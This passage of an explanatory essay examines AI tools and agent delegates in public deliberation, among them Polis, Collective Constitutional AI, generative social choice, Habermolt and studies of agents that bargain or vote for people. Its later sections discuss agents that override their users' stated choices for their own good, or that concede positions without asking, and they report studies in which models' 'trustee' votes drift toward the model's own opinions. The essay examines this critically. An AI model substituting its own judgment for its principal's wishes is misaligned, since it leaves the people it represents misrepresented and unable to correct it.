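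Participants write the statements in Polis, so the software can't attribute to them things they didn't say, and a council can see where they disagree. But it may miss a compromise that nobody submitted, and the votes don't show people's reasons. The score also protects only the groups that the software finds. Forty farmers whose votes otherwise resemble their neighbours' wouldn't form a group of their own, so their shared objection would barely lower a statement's score.

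### Turning public statements into rules for a model

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used Polis to let members of the public write rules for a language model. The AI company Anthropic trains its models to follow a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language. Its researchers and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

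The organisers made many decisions. They left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because they had trouble with the data in a trial run without this filter. They provided 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution could not carry out, such as having the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements. The organisers kept those with the highest group-aware consensus scores until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The cut-off was 0.723, roughly what a statement scores if 85% of each of the two opinion groups agree with it.

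They then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The first model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did as well as the second on tests of language and mathematics. On contentious topics, the first tended to reframe the matter positively where the second might refuse to answer.

This shows that public statements can change how a model behaves, but not that the model does what the public asked. Huang and colleagues did not measure that directly, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow any particular principle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) also objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring makes this less true than in a simple vote, since strong opposition in the smaller group could keep a statement out. But a principle that mattered greatly to a minority could not be included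 unless most of the other group liked it too.

### Several statements instead of one

Fish and colleagues let a minority's view into the result without asking the majority to accept it. Their method, generative social choice, produces a short list of statements that may contradict one another. Suppose 100 residents are to have five statements. The method works like this:

1. It looks for the statement that at least 20 people would rate as highly as possible.
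2. It adds that statement to the list and assigns the 20 people who like it most to it.
3. It sets those 20 aside and repeats the search with the rest, until everyone has a statement.

The list then satisfies a condition called *balanced justified representation*. If 20 or more people would all give some possible statement a certain rating or higher, at least one of them must be assigned a statement that they rate at least that highly.

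This condition requires only one satisfied member in a group of 20, but it applies to every group of that size, so at most 19 people who share a view can end up with something worse. If 60 residents agree, at least 41 must be well represented. A group of 19 has no guarantee. The council could protect smaller groups by allowing more statements, but residents would then have more to read.

The guarantee also assumes that the language model can do two things perfectly: predict how any participant would rate any statement, and find the best statement for a group out of all those anyone could write. GPT-4o came fairly close on the first. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, and it put 86.7% of pairs of differing ratings in the right order. It had trouble finding subgroups who might agree, so the researchers used a separate clustering program for that. The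 method is also expensive because each search takes many calls to a language model.

In a trial on abortion, 100 US residents explained their views, and the method produced five statements. Three supported a right to abortion, one opposed it, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but would allow it in cases of special hardship. A further 100 people rated these statements and five others that GPT-4o had written in response to a single request for a list. The researchers then assigned 20 people to each statement on each list in the way that gave the highest average rating:

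| | Generative social choice | A single request to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of own statement (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People it captured "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| People it captured less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint (20 would break the guarantee) | 5 | 9 |

People felt well represented by the more elaborate method's list, but almost as well represented by the simple list, so most of the benefit seems to come from having five statements. The more elaborate method is easier to defend as fair when the stakes are high, provided its predictions are accurate. Fish and colleagues suggest checking the predictions by letting participants vote on the final list alongside statements of their own.

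Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, prove a weaker guarantee that still holds when answers are imperfect, but weakens as the errors grow. They also replace the fixed number of statements with a word limit. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, the nine get nine-tenths of the words. If both views got statements of equal length, the debate could look evenly split.

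The program did better than four simpler methods on three sets of drug reviews and on comments by 41 people from a Polis discussion in Bowling Green, Kentucky. However, GPT-4o did the scoring with a different set of instructions, and its ratings correlated only weakly with those the program had used to choose the statements. Both sets of ratings were supposed to measure the same people's preferences, so at least one of them must often have been wrong.

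### Does a consensus hide disagreement?

A group can agree on a sentence because each member reads it differently. Suppose everyone in Súdwest-Fryslân endorsed the statement "We want sustainable energy that respects the landscape." Some would take this to mean a few large wind parks and others would take it to mean none, so they would disagree again at the first planning application. In 1995, Quebec came within about a percentage point of voting for sovereignty, even though the referendum question left real doubt about what a "yes" would authorise. Canada later passed a law that lets its House of Commons judge whether such a question is clear enough.

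A system that selects drafts for their predicted approval could reward vague, inoffensive wording. Fish and colleagues require each statement to express a whole viewpoint partly because they expected such wording otherwise. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) present a tool they built for practising how to find a consensus. They score proposals on how specific they are and whether they acknowledge other views.

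The best evidence against the objection comes from Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They measure how ambiguous a policy is by asking a varied set of readers whether it allows or forbids particular cases. If x is the average judgement that the policy allows a case, from 0 to 1, the disagreement about that case is

d = 4x(1 − x)

A case scores 0 when all the readers give the same clear answer and 1 when they split evenly. If nine out of ten readers think the policy allows the case, it scores 0.36. The policy's score is the average over all the cases.

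Dong and colleagues found that vaguer statements did not win broader support in two large public discussions, contrary to their expectation. Vague wording seemed to turn strong agreement into mild agreement without winning over opponents. This is encouraging, but the readers were language models, which the researchers had compared with human readers on only one subject. The finding also covers only statements from existing discussions, so a system that repeatedly picks the most agreeable of 16 drafts might still find vague ones that win broad support.

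Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can include disagreement. A statement can record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which gives the group an agenda for its next discussion. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) likewise notes that the Habermas Machine could be instructed to highlight disagreement. But instructions may not be enough while the machine still selects for approval, because a draft that acknowledges a dispute would have to win more approval than one that plays it down.

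A council could check for this before it adopts a text. It could ask the residents who endorsed the statement about the landscape whether the statement allows twelve turbines in one field, or one turbine beside each of twelve villages. If their answers differ, they haven't agreed on where the turbines should go, and the council should state that in the text.

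## What happens when agents deliberate in people's place?

With an AI mediator, participants still do the writing and ranking themselves. On Habermolt, a public website, AI representatives do that work, taking part in discussions while their users are away. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, according to its developers' own account, *Habermolt*.

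### From an interview to a consensus

Imagine that Sanne, who rents a house in Súdwest-Fryslân, signs up. An agent chats with her and saves whatever seems worth remembering in its *memory*, a single text document. If she mentions that she distrusts energy companies, the agent can use this in every discussion it joins from then on. Sanne also sets how often the agent becomes active. Each time, it looks through the open discussions and joins those for which it judges that it knows her well enough. It then works through these steps:

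1. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences from its memory of her. Its instructions are to begin with a clear claim, give her strongest reason and avoid words such as "however". If the memory gives no clear signal, it should write that it has no clear position.
2. It reads the other agents' opinions. If an important position seems to be missing, it can propose a statement that the whole group might support.
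3. It ranks all the proposed statements by how well they fit her views.

The site combines the agents' rankings using the Schulze method and displays the winner as the group's consensus. Sanne doesn't need to know that the discussion exists. She can also send her agent to a particular discussion, and the agent will first interview her about the topic.

Discussions have no rounds and no fixed end. The site recalculates the winner whenever an agent adds a statement or a user edits something. For agents that have already ranked the statements, the site puts a new one in the middle of their lists until they become active again. This helps whichever statement is ahead, although the developers call it an unbiased starting position. A statement in the middle loses to any statement that most agents have placed in the top half of their lists, and the leader will usually be one of those. The new statement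 can win only once enough agents have ranked it themselves, which may rarely happen, since the developers found just one ranking per agent in each discussion.

Sanne can edit everything her agent produces, including its memory. She can rewrite an opinion herself, ask the agent to rewrite it, or withdraw it. Users are unlikely to check unprompted, so the site emails them every week about the recent contribution that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

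### Opinions that sound alike

If agents know their users, agents in the same discussion should write different things. The developers tested this by measuring how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means that two texts have practically the same meaning:

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, on Habermolt | 0.745 | 766 |
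| By an outside agent connected to the site | 0.747 | 107 |
| After interviewing the user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". The developers note that all but one of the agents had a substantial memory of their user, but they counted any memory over 200 characters, or two to three sentences, as substantial.

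Agents with more text about their users in memory wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more similar to other agents' opinions (a correlation of 0.15). A likely explanation is that the model gives its usual answer when the memory doesn't cover the topic.

The gap between 0.745 and 0.649 is weak evidence by itself. It rests on only 33 interviews, and people who send an agent to a particular discussion probably have stronger views on it than people whose agents join on their own. But *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* found the same uniformity among simulated Koreans answering questions from a national survey on the environment. Two real respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices 4% to 8% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for two simulated ones.

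Discussion among agents may not bring out much variety either. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, describes 1,000 discussions among groups of five agents, each representing an invented American. Each group wrote a policy for swarms of AI agents that work together. Every group finished at the earliest point the researchers allowed, because the agents already agreed, and 916 of the 1,000 policies required a human to approve certain actions. The rule each invented person most wanted appeared in their own group's policy 90% of the time, and in the policy of a group that didn't represent them 69% of the time.

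This makes the number of agents misleading. A council that received those 54 opinions might think it had heard from 54 people, when much of the text was what one model tends to write about the subject. The ranking stage would then count that model's habits 54 times. Agents with nothing relevant in memory should abstain or ask their users first. The organisers could publish the number of abstentions, as pollsters do with "don't knows".

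### Agreeable statements and usable ones

Habermolt uses the agents' opinions to produce a final statement. Its developers wanted this statement to be *representative*, meaning that the agents recognise it as their own position, and *actionable*, meaning that a policymaker could use it to draft policy. They rated actionability from 1 to 5. A demand that AI systems be transparent and accountable scores 2. A rule that companies must publish specified documents within 30 days of releasing a model, with a yearly independent audit, scores 4.

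The two qualities tend to conflict. A statement that names who must do what, and by when, gives people something to object to. To see how much, the developers compared ten ways of producing a statement, using ten of the site's discussions. Two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, acted as judges. For each agent in a discussion, a judge read the agent's memory and opinion and decided whether a statement represented them better than a baseline did. The baseline was a statement that a single model had written after reading all the opinions. Four of the ten methods show the pattern:

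| Method | Preferred to the baseline (OpenAI / Anthropic judge) | Actionable, 1 to 5 (OpenAI / Anthropic judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own procedure | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| The same rankings with another voting rule | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| A single model told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| A single model with standard instructions (the baseline) | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |

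Habermolt's procedure produced the most representative statements, but they were vague, even though its agents are told to rank vague statements low. The single model told to be specific produced the most actionable statements. Replacing the Schulze method made little difference, so the voting rule does not cause this conflict between representative and actionable statements. The developers also worried that agents would write statements to win instead of to represent their users. They found no sign of this, since methods that gave agents a ready-made list to rank were much less representative.

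How severe the conflict is depends on which model is the judge. According to the OpenAI model, only about a quarter of agents preferred the specific statement to the baseline, so a council that asks for specifics would lose most of its support. According to the Anthropic model, 87% did, almost as many as preferred Habermolt's own statement, so the council would lose very little. The developers' graph hides this disagreement by averaging the two judges. No user took part in the comparison.

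The developers suggest that a model could rewrite the winning statement to be more specific. This could help, but no agent would have ranked the new details and no user would have seen them. If a model added "forty hectares" to a consensus that Friesland needs more solar power, the group would not have agreed to that number. The group would need to rank the specific versions too.

### Few users correct their agents

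Of the 91 people whose Habermolt agents had given an opinion, only 8 had revised one. The other 83 may have been content with the opinions their agents gave, or may never have looked at them.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial with real money at stake, suggests that agents can represent people badly without those people noticing. In the trial, 69 of the company's employees let agents buy and sell belongings for them. Each agent interviewed its user for less than ten minutes, received a budget of $100, and then bargained with the other agents without checking back with the user. In the version of the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought its user a snowboard that he already owned. It had understood his taste well, but had not learned from the short interview that he had the snowboard.

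Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person's agent to run on Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent. Yet people rated the two models' deals about equally fair (4.05 and 4.06, where 4 is perfectly fair). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one version and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. If people don't notice when their agent gets them a worse price, they are even less likely to notice when it argues weakly in a discussion they didn't attend.

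The few corrections users made on Habermolt show what goes wrong when agents write opinions for them. The developers have records of 15 criticisms, about half of them prompted by a reminder. Some users toned down claims, for instance by changing "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". Others wanted a second position mentioned alongside the first. One user could not understand the opinion their agent had written and asked for it to "be simpler".

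The first two complaints probably stem from the agents' instructions, which forbid hedging and presenting both sides. The developers wanted to avoid bland summaries, and they had some reason to, since the opinions are so alike. But when a person has a qualified view, the agent's opinion leaves out the qualifications. Users' criticism didn't always fix the problem. One user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point but still concluded in favour of a world government, and the user gave up.

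A successful correction usually changes the agent's memory, and so its future opinions, but not the opinions it has already given in other discussions. An agent that has joined thirty discussions could leave the same mistake in all of them, so the most active agents are the hardest to correct. The site also can't distinguish a user whose agent misunderstood her from one who has changed her mind. The developers propose asking users which it was. The answers would be useful because misunderstandings count against the agents, while changes of mind may be a sign that deliberation is working.

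### What makes an agent influential

Even an agent that understands its user perfectly can be more or less effective in a discussion. Anthis and colleagues measured this with a task that made agreement harder. Groups of five agents, again representing invented people, divided a budget among four priorities. When the topic was privacy, for example, the priorities were requiring consent for the use of personal data, limiting government surveillance, collecting less data, and paying people for their data. After each round of messages, another model, called the Policy Writer, drafted a new budget.

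The researchers measured influence by how close the final budget came to the one a person had wanted beforehand:

similarity = 100 − ½ Σₖ |pₖ − gₖ|

Here pₖ is the percentage that the person wanted for priority k, and gₖ is the percentage it gets in the group's final budget. Suppose a person wants to divide the money 50, 30, 10 and 10, and the group settles on 30, 30, 20 and 20. The differences are 20, 0, 10 and 10, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the similarity is 100 − 20 = 80. The formula takes half because every point that one priority loses goes to another, so the sum counts it twice.

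A person with average wishes will score high on this measure whatever the agent does. The researchers therefore assigned the agents' characteristics at random and compared average scores over 5,947 discussions. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, were less cooperative, stated their person's preferred percentages or spoke later in each round. Whether they argued with logic or with personal appeals made no difference. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least, while three other models were about equal.

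Anthis and colleagues repeated the experiment with five versions of Google's Gemini and found the same pattern. The last column of the table multiplies each effect by the full range they tested:

| Difference between agents | Gain in similarity | Gain over the full range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 more words per message (range 5 to 100) | 0.36 | 3.4 |
| One step less cooperative (range 10 to 1) | 0.34 | 3.1 |
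| Stating the person's percentages | 2.45 | 2.5 |
| Speaking one place later (range first to fifth) | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| The most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.28 | 1.3 |

These effects are substantial compared with the benefit of having an agent. The final budget was 75.0% similar to what a person wanted if an agent had represented that person in the group, and 68.8% similar if none had, so representation added about six points on average. If the first four effects simply add up, the results for a long-winded, stubborn agent that quotes numbers and speaks last would differ by nearly 11 points from those for a brief, obliging one that quotes none and speaks first.

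These advantages have little to do with whose views deserve more weight. Wordiness was random in the experiment, although a resident with a lot at stake may well have more to write. Organisers could remove some of the advantages with simple rules, such as a word limit, a rotating order of speakers, one model for all agents, and a standard form for everyone's percentages. Anthis and colleagues suggest a similar rule, a fixed number of turns that each agent can use when it likes, but nobody has tested it. Stubbornness would be harder to regulate, because a rule that makes agents give way would most hurt the people with good reason not to.

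Stubborn agents don't always get more for the people they represent. In Anthropic's market, employees who told their agents to bargain hard sold no more, earned no more once their higher asking prices were taken into account, and paid no less. This may be because a buyer in a market can walk away from a stubborn seller, whereas nobody can leave a budget discussion and the Policy Writer tries to accommodate whatever the agents keep repeating. The two studies also used different models and measures, which could explain the difference.

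### Speaking for oneself or through an agent

For the last part of their study, Anthis and colleagues recruited 746 American adults, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and party to resemble the population. They had registered their hypotheses beforehand. Each person went through three ways of making a budget, in random order and on different topics:

- **Speaking for oneself.** The participant joined a discussion with four AI agents that played invented people.
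- **An agent.** An agent interviewed the participant and then represented them in a discussion with other agents.
- **A single AI.** The Policy Writer interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget alone.

At the end, participants gave the three an average of 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of 10 for satisfaction. On this scale, using an agent closed a little over half of the gap between the single AI and speaking for oneself. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction and 82% of the gap in fairness. The 68% comes from a different questionnaire, which participants filled in after each process. The share varies a good deal from one measure to another. The middle columns below give each advantage over the single AI in standardised units:

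| Measure | Agent | Speaking for oneself | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction, ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The order is the same on every line, so it is fairly safe to conclude that people preferred an agent to a single AI and liked speaking for themselves best. The difference between an agent and speaking for oneself was statistically significant on every measure except fairness.

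But the study doesn't compare agents with a citizens' assembly, because even in the "direct" discussions the participant was the only human. Some participants found the chatbots hard to keep up with, and none could learn what their neighbours think or get to know them. When the researchers asked participants to compare an agent with a discussion among people, opinions were evenly split, but the participants had to imagine the discussion. The budgets were also hypothetical, and people might mind an agent's concessions more if the money were real.

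Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, but how accurate they thought the agents were explained almost none of their preference for speaking for themselves. If this holds up, better predictions won't close the remaining gap, because people want to take part as well as have their views counted. One participant wrote of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview", and another that the agent had been "steamrolled". Participants with less cooperative agents also had a stronger preference for using an agent over speaking for themselves, so the cooperative agents that make a discussion pleasant may disappoint the people they represent.

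### Votes that almost nobody casts

Agents look more attractive where people already hardly take part. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with investment funds. Millions of people own shares through these funds, and the managers vote on company proposals, for example on climate policy, without knowing what the investors want. Some funds now let investors pick a voting policy from a short menu. In a trial by the fund company Vanguard, 2% of eligible investors picked one.

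Under the proposal, each investor's agent would learn their views from questions and interviews and then estimate the chance πᵢ that they would support a given proposal. The fund would weight this by the investor's share of the money, vᵢ:

support = Σᵢ vᵢ πᵢ

Suppose investors who own 60% of a fund each have a 40% chance of supporting a climate proposal. Those who own another 25% have a 90% chance, and those who own the remaining 15% have an 80% chance. Support is then 24 + 22.5 + 12 = 58.5%. The paper also allows the fund to turn each estimate into a yes or a no before adding them up. The whole first group would then count as opposed, and support would fall to 40%. If the estimates are accurate, the first figure is right, since two in five people in that group would vote yes. Rounding treats a slight leaning as a firm vote, so a fund that votes with the majority could vote against what the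 majority wants.

Nobody has run a trial in company votes yet, but they suit a first one because the options are fixed and researchers can compare the agents' predictions with how investors actually vote. The results would show less about democracy, since influence in company votes depends on wealth. A trial would also have to overcome the low participation that made the menu fail. Answering an agent's questions takes more effort than choosing one policy from a list, and 98% of Vanguard's investors didn't choose one. If an investor never answered, the agent would have to guess their views from age, income or past investments, and would then be simulating the investor rather than representing them.

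The main alternative is an investor assembly, in which about 150 randomly chosen investors discuss the trade-offs and write guidelines for the fund. Fulay and colleagues concede that their system only adds up individual views, while an assembly can arrive at a common one. They describe agents as a prelude or complement to assemblies and leave open whether agents could ever reproduce what happens when people deliberate.

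### When nobody's mind changes

Much of the effect of a good deliberation is on the people who take part. They hear arguments they hadn't considered and learn what their neighbours can't accept, and some of them change their minds. Many theorists of deliberative democracy see this as the main advantage of deliberation over a vote. If agents deliberate in people's place, their users may learn nothing from the process.

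Anthis and colleagues' experiment seems reassuring, because people changed their answers almost as much when an agent deliberated for them as when they deliberated themselves. Participants divided a budget themselves before and after each process. Their answers moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they had spoken for themselves and by 13.9, about 90% as much, when an agent had spoken for them. The difference is statistically significant.

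That figure probably makes agents look better than they would be in use. Participants could learn from the debate because they followed their agent's discussion as it happened and the researchers asked for their reactions after each round. Habermolt's users don't follow the discussion and may never read the result. The 13.9 points also include changes that would appear whenever people answered a second time, because people rarely divide 100 points the same way twice. The experiment had no group that answered twice without a discussion, so the part due to discussion could be much smaller than either number. Even a large shift doesn't show that people understood the issue better afterwards.

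An agent can also change position while its user does not. The agents in this experiment could adapt what they argued for if the discussion undermined their user's reasons. Suppose Sanne's agent enters a discussion opposed to a solar field and hears that the owner will pay to insulate rented homes nearby. It decides that this would persuade her and stops objecting. If it is right, the group gets the outcome Sanne would have helped to bring about, which is all that Jarrett and colleagues' definition of a faithful representative requires. But she hasn't heard the argument, and when the panels go up she may oppose them as much as before. If the agent is wrong, it has also failed to use her vote against the field as she would have done.

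Some evidence suggests that language models don't change their positions in deliberation as people do. In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* reran it with 498 agents, each based on a real survey respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. Among real panel members who took a side, support for finishing the reactors was 59.3% before the three-day discussion and 59.2% after it. Discussion moved the agents' support by up to 18 points, depending on the model, and a majority of agents ended up against finishing the reactors with all six models.

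The agents weren't persuading one another. The groups' final positions were similar even when each agent could see only its own messages. Agents were less likely to change sides when an argument came from another participant than when the same argument had no named source. When the researchers presented the argument as something the agent itself had written earlier, 81% to 93% changed sides. In related tests on other questions, adding one line that restated an agent's starting position prevented most of the shift in positions.

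These agents knew five facts about a person and had three short rounds of debate instead of three days with experts, so an agent that has interviewed its user might do better. Still, if one line in the instructions can determine whether agents change position, the fact that they did is poor evidence that their users would have been persuaded. It would be safer for the agent to report the new argument to its user and ask whether it changes their mind, at least when the answer could affect the result.

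How much is lost depends on what the agents replace. Fund investors who never vote lose almost nothing, and an agent that explains its votes might get some of them interested. Residents who would otherwise have met in a forum like the Frisian one lose the arguments, the chance to get to know people who disagree with them, and some practice in politics. Gudiño-Rosero cites this last loss, "political deskilling", as one reason to build agents that support political parties instead of standing in for citizens.

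Agents might be more useful for preparing people for a discussion than for replacing it. The Korean simulations got public opinion wrong, but the agents in them raised varied arguments on both sides and nearly doubled their stock of reasons during the discussion. A council could have agents debate a plan first and give residents the arguments to read before they meet. It would need to add objections that residents send in, because nobody has yet checked whether the agents' arguments include the ones that matter to real people.

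## When does an agent's help become paternalism?

An agent that speaks for someone can misrepresent them by accident, or deliberately for their own good. Suppose a resident of Súdwest-Fryslân wants to give 30 points to the market, but her agent gives them to the municipality. The agent was paternalistic if it understood what she wanted but acted on a different view of what would be good for her, rather than misreading her by mistake.

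In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposes three conditions. A paternalistic act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, it happens without that person's consent, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will benefit them. Software may have no beliefs or motives, so for an agent the third condition has to apply to the rule it follows and the purpose its designers had in writing that rule. The same 30 points can move for several reasons:

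| Why the agent moved the points | What this is | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| It misread a sarcastic comment about energy companies | Error | Better estimates, and a check with her |
| It calculated that the municipality's plan would save her money | Paternalism | Limits on what it may do without her |
| Its designers wanted a fairer result for her neighbours | Disloyalty | Leaving fairness to the common procedure |
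| She had told it to choose whatever was cheapest for her | Delegation | Nothing, if she knew what she was agreeing to |

More accurate agents wouldn't necessarily be less paternalistic, because designers who trust an agent's understanding of its users may be more willing to let it overrule those users.

An agent may influence how people decide or change what the council hears from them, but it rarely stops anyone from doing anything. Nir Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a wider definition of paternalism that fits these cases, because it also covers interference with a person's decision-making and acts that ignore the person's values.

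Philosophers also distinguish soft from hard paternalism. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a damaged bridge. A *soft* paternalist, in Joel Feinberg's sense, would stop him only to find out whether he knows about the damage and is acting voluntarily, and would then let him cross if he still wants to. A *hard* paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. In a separate distinction, a *weak* paternalist interferes only when people choose poor means to their own ends, while a *strong* paternalist also overrules the ends. An agent that moves a resident's points to serve her own aim, after she has heard its argument and refused, is therefore both a weak and a hard paternalist.

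### When stated reasons outrank choices

Paternalism can enter when an agent ranks a person's values. The Delft method that gives motivations priority over choices adjusts a participant's ranking when the two seem to conflict. The best defence of this is that the motivations are in the participant's own words and the aim is to describe the person accurately, not to improve their life. That defence holds as long as the ranking is treated as an estimate and the council can still see the original points.

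It fails if the ranking replaces the points. Jelle, the imaginary resident, gave the market 30 points because companies would take charge. After the correction, his scores were 70 for cost-effectiveness, 70 for landscape, 60 for leadership, 50 for cooperation and 30 for self-determination. Suppose a later program rates each option by adding up the scores of the values that his corrected matrix links to it. (The Delft researchers do not propose this.) The municipality gets 280. The market, Jelle's favourite option, gets only 60 and comes last of the six. Because he gave a reason for supporting it, leadership is the only value still linked to it.

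That is an error in the arithmetic. It would become paternalism if the council knew that Jelle preferred the market and used the ranking anyway, because it thought his values showed what was really good for him. The simplest protection is to use people's choices where they have made them, and estimated values only for questions they haven't answered.

### Inviting someone to reconsider

When a participant's choices and reasons really conflict, Liscio and colleagues want the agent to prompt the participant to reflect, and to let them change the choice or add a reason. Suppose a resident gives 70 points to a few large sites but writes that villages should decide for themselves. The agent would point out the conflict and ask whether she wants to change anything.

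This is soft paternalism at most. On Feinberg's view, others may give a person information and point out flaws in their reasoning, provided they then respect the choice. People may even welcome it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people who read advice on dilemmas tended to pick an adviser that reasoned from their values but recommended a different decision from the one those values seemed to support. The study did not record whether they reconsidered anything. But in the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions.

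Whether the invitation is acceptable therefore depends on how the agent makes it. A button marked "correct my points" implies that the points are wrong. Such a label is a *nudge*, which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define as a way of presenting choices that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing the incentives. For example, more employees save for a pension when they are enrolled in a plan by default, even though they can opt out at any time.

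Thaler and Sunstein argue that nudges respect freedom because every option remains open, and that some influence is unavoidable. A consultation website has to list its six options in some order, for instance, and whatever comes first may get more points. Dworkin discusses three objections:

- **People may not know about the nudge.** Sunstein accepts that officials should not hide what they are doing. Disclosure may also cost little, since in a study of end-of-life care a default worked just as well when people knew why someone had chosen it.
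- **Some nudges exploit poor reasoning.** The pension default works because people tend to leave things as they are, which is not a reason to save.
- **Some nudges may be manipulative.** Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and people's own judgements are a poor guide. In one set of experiments, respondents on the left supported nudges illustrated with liberal aims and opposed the same kinds of nudge when the aims were conservative. Respondents on the right did the opposite.

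The second objection is much more serious in a consultation than in a pension plan. An employee who saves out of inertia still has a pension. But a council consults residents to learn what they think, and it learns very little from answers given out of inertia. The claim that influence is unavoidable doesn't resolve the objection, because organisers can show the options in random order so that no option benefits overall.

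An invitation to reconsider can meet the same standard. The agent can ask once and include "leave both as they are" among the possible answers. It can also put the same question to some people whose answers look consistent, so that the organisers learn whether the question itself moves people in one direction. The organisers should also allow that answers that seem to conflict may not. For example, a resident may want villages to decide and expect most of them to choose a few large sites.

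Sunstein now wants AI to do more of this work. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes "choice engines" that make up for people's missing information and biases while leaving the final choice to them. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. Mill and Friedrich Hayek defended free choice partly because people usually know their own circumstances best, and that argument weakens if a program has better information. Mill's other argument, that a person's way of living is best because it is their own, still holds. A similar argument for democracy is that residents are entitled to a say because they will live with the decision, whether or not they are the best judges of it.

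### What people would want if they knew more

An agent might go further and act on the preferences a person would have with better information. Suppose a resident gives no points to the few large sites because she believes turbines cause illness. Her agent has read the research, concludes she would change her mind if she read it too, and gives the sites 40 points in her name.

This has a serious philosophical defence in *full information* accounts. As Norlin (1995) summarises them, a person's good is roughly whatever she would choose for herself if she fully grasped, imaginatively as well as intellectually, her situation and the lives open to her. In Peter Railton's version, it is what this informed self would want her actual self to want, since the two are in different positions. For example, someone who knew everything would not need a public meeting about turbines, but might well want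 her uninformed self to attend one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "extrapolated volition" applies a similar idea to what AI systems should aim for.

This is attractive because the standard comes from the person. Ben-Moshe calls interference *internal* paternalism when it measures people's judgements against their own point of view, including their true or ideal self, and *external* paternalism when the standard comes from elsewhere. If the agent is right about the resident, it is following her values more closely than she did.

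Connie Rosati, a leading critic of full information accounts, argues that the judgements of a fully informed self have no authority over the actual person. Part of her case, as Beaulieu explains in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, is that these accounts start from people's current motives, although people can hold ideals that conflict with those motives. A self-interested resident may wish she were more public-spirited. More facts about electricity prices would help her pursue her own interest, but they wouldn't help her decide which kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that personal ideals can count among a person's motives, so the informed self would take them into account.

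That reply may successfully defend the theory, but a theory of what is good for someone doesn't establish that an agent may act on it. A doctor can know that an operation would be good for a patient and still need the patient's consent. The agent also has to guess what the informed self would want, and that guess will probably draw partly on the language model's own opinions.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested this with four language models and 100 invented American voters. In the delegate condition, a model predicted how each voter would vote. In the trustee condition, it estimated how well a yes or a no would serve the voter and chose the better one. One version of the calculation divides the next 30 years into six periods:

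U = Σₜ αᵗ uₜ

Here uₜ is a score from 0 to 100 for period t, numbered from 0 to 5, and α is the weight given to the future. At α = 1 all periods count equally, and at lower values later periods count less. For a hypothetical resident, a yes to a wind park scores 40 in the first five years and 60 in every later period, while a no scores 70 and then 50. At α = 1, yes wins by 340 to 320. At α = 0.5, no wins by 118 to 98. Her scores are the same in both cases, so whoever sets α decides her vote.

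The researchers also asked each model for its own position, without describing a voter. On contested subjects such as immigration and the minimum wage, this is how often the votes matched that position:

| Invented voters | Model predicts their vote | Model votes for their long-term interests |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
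| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

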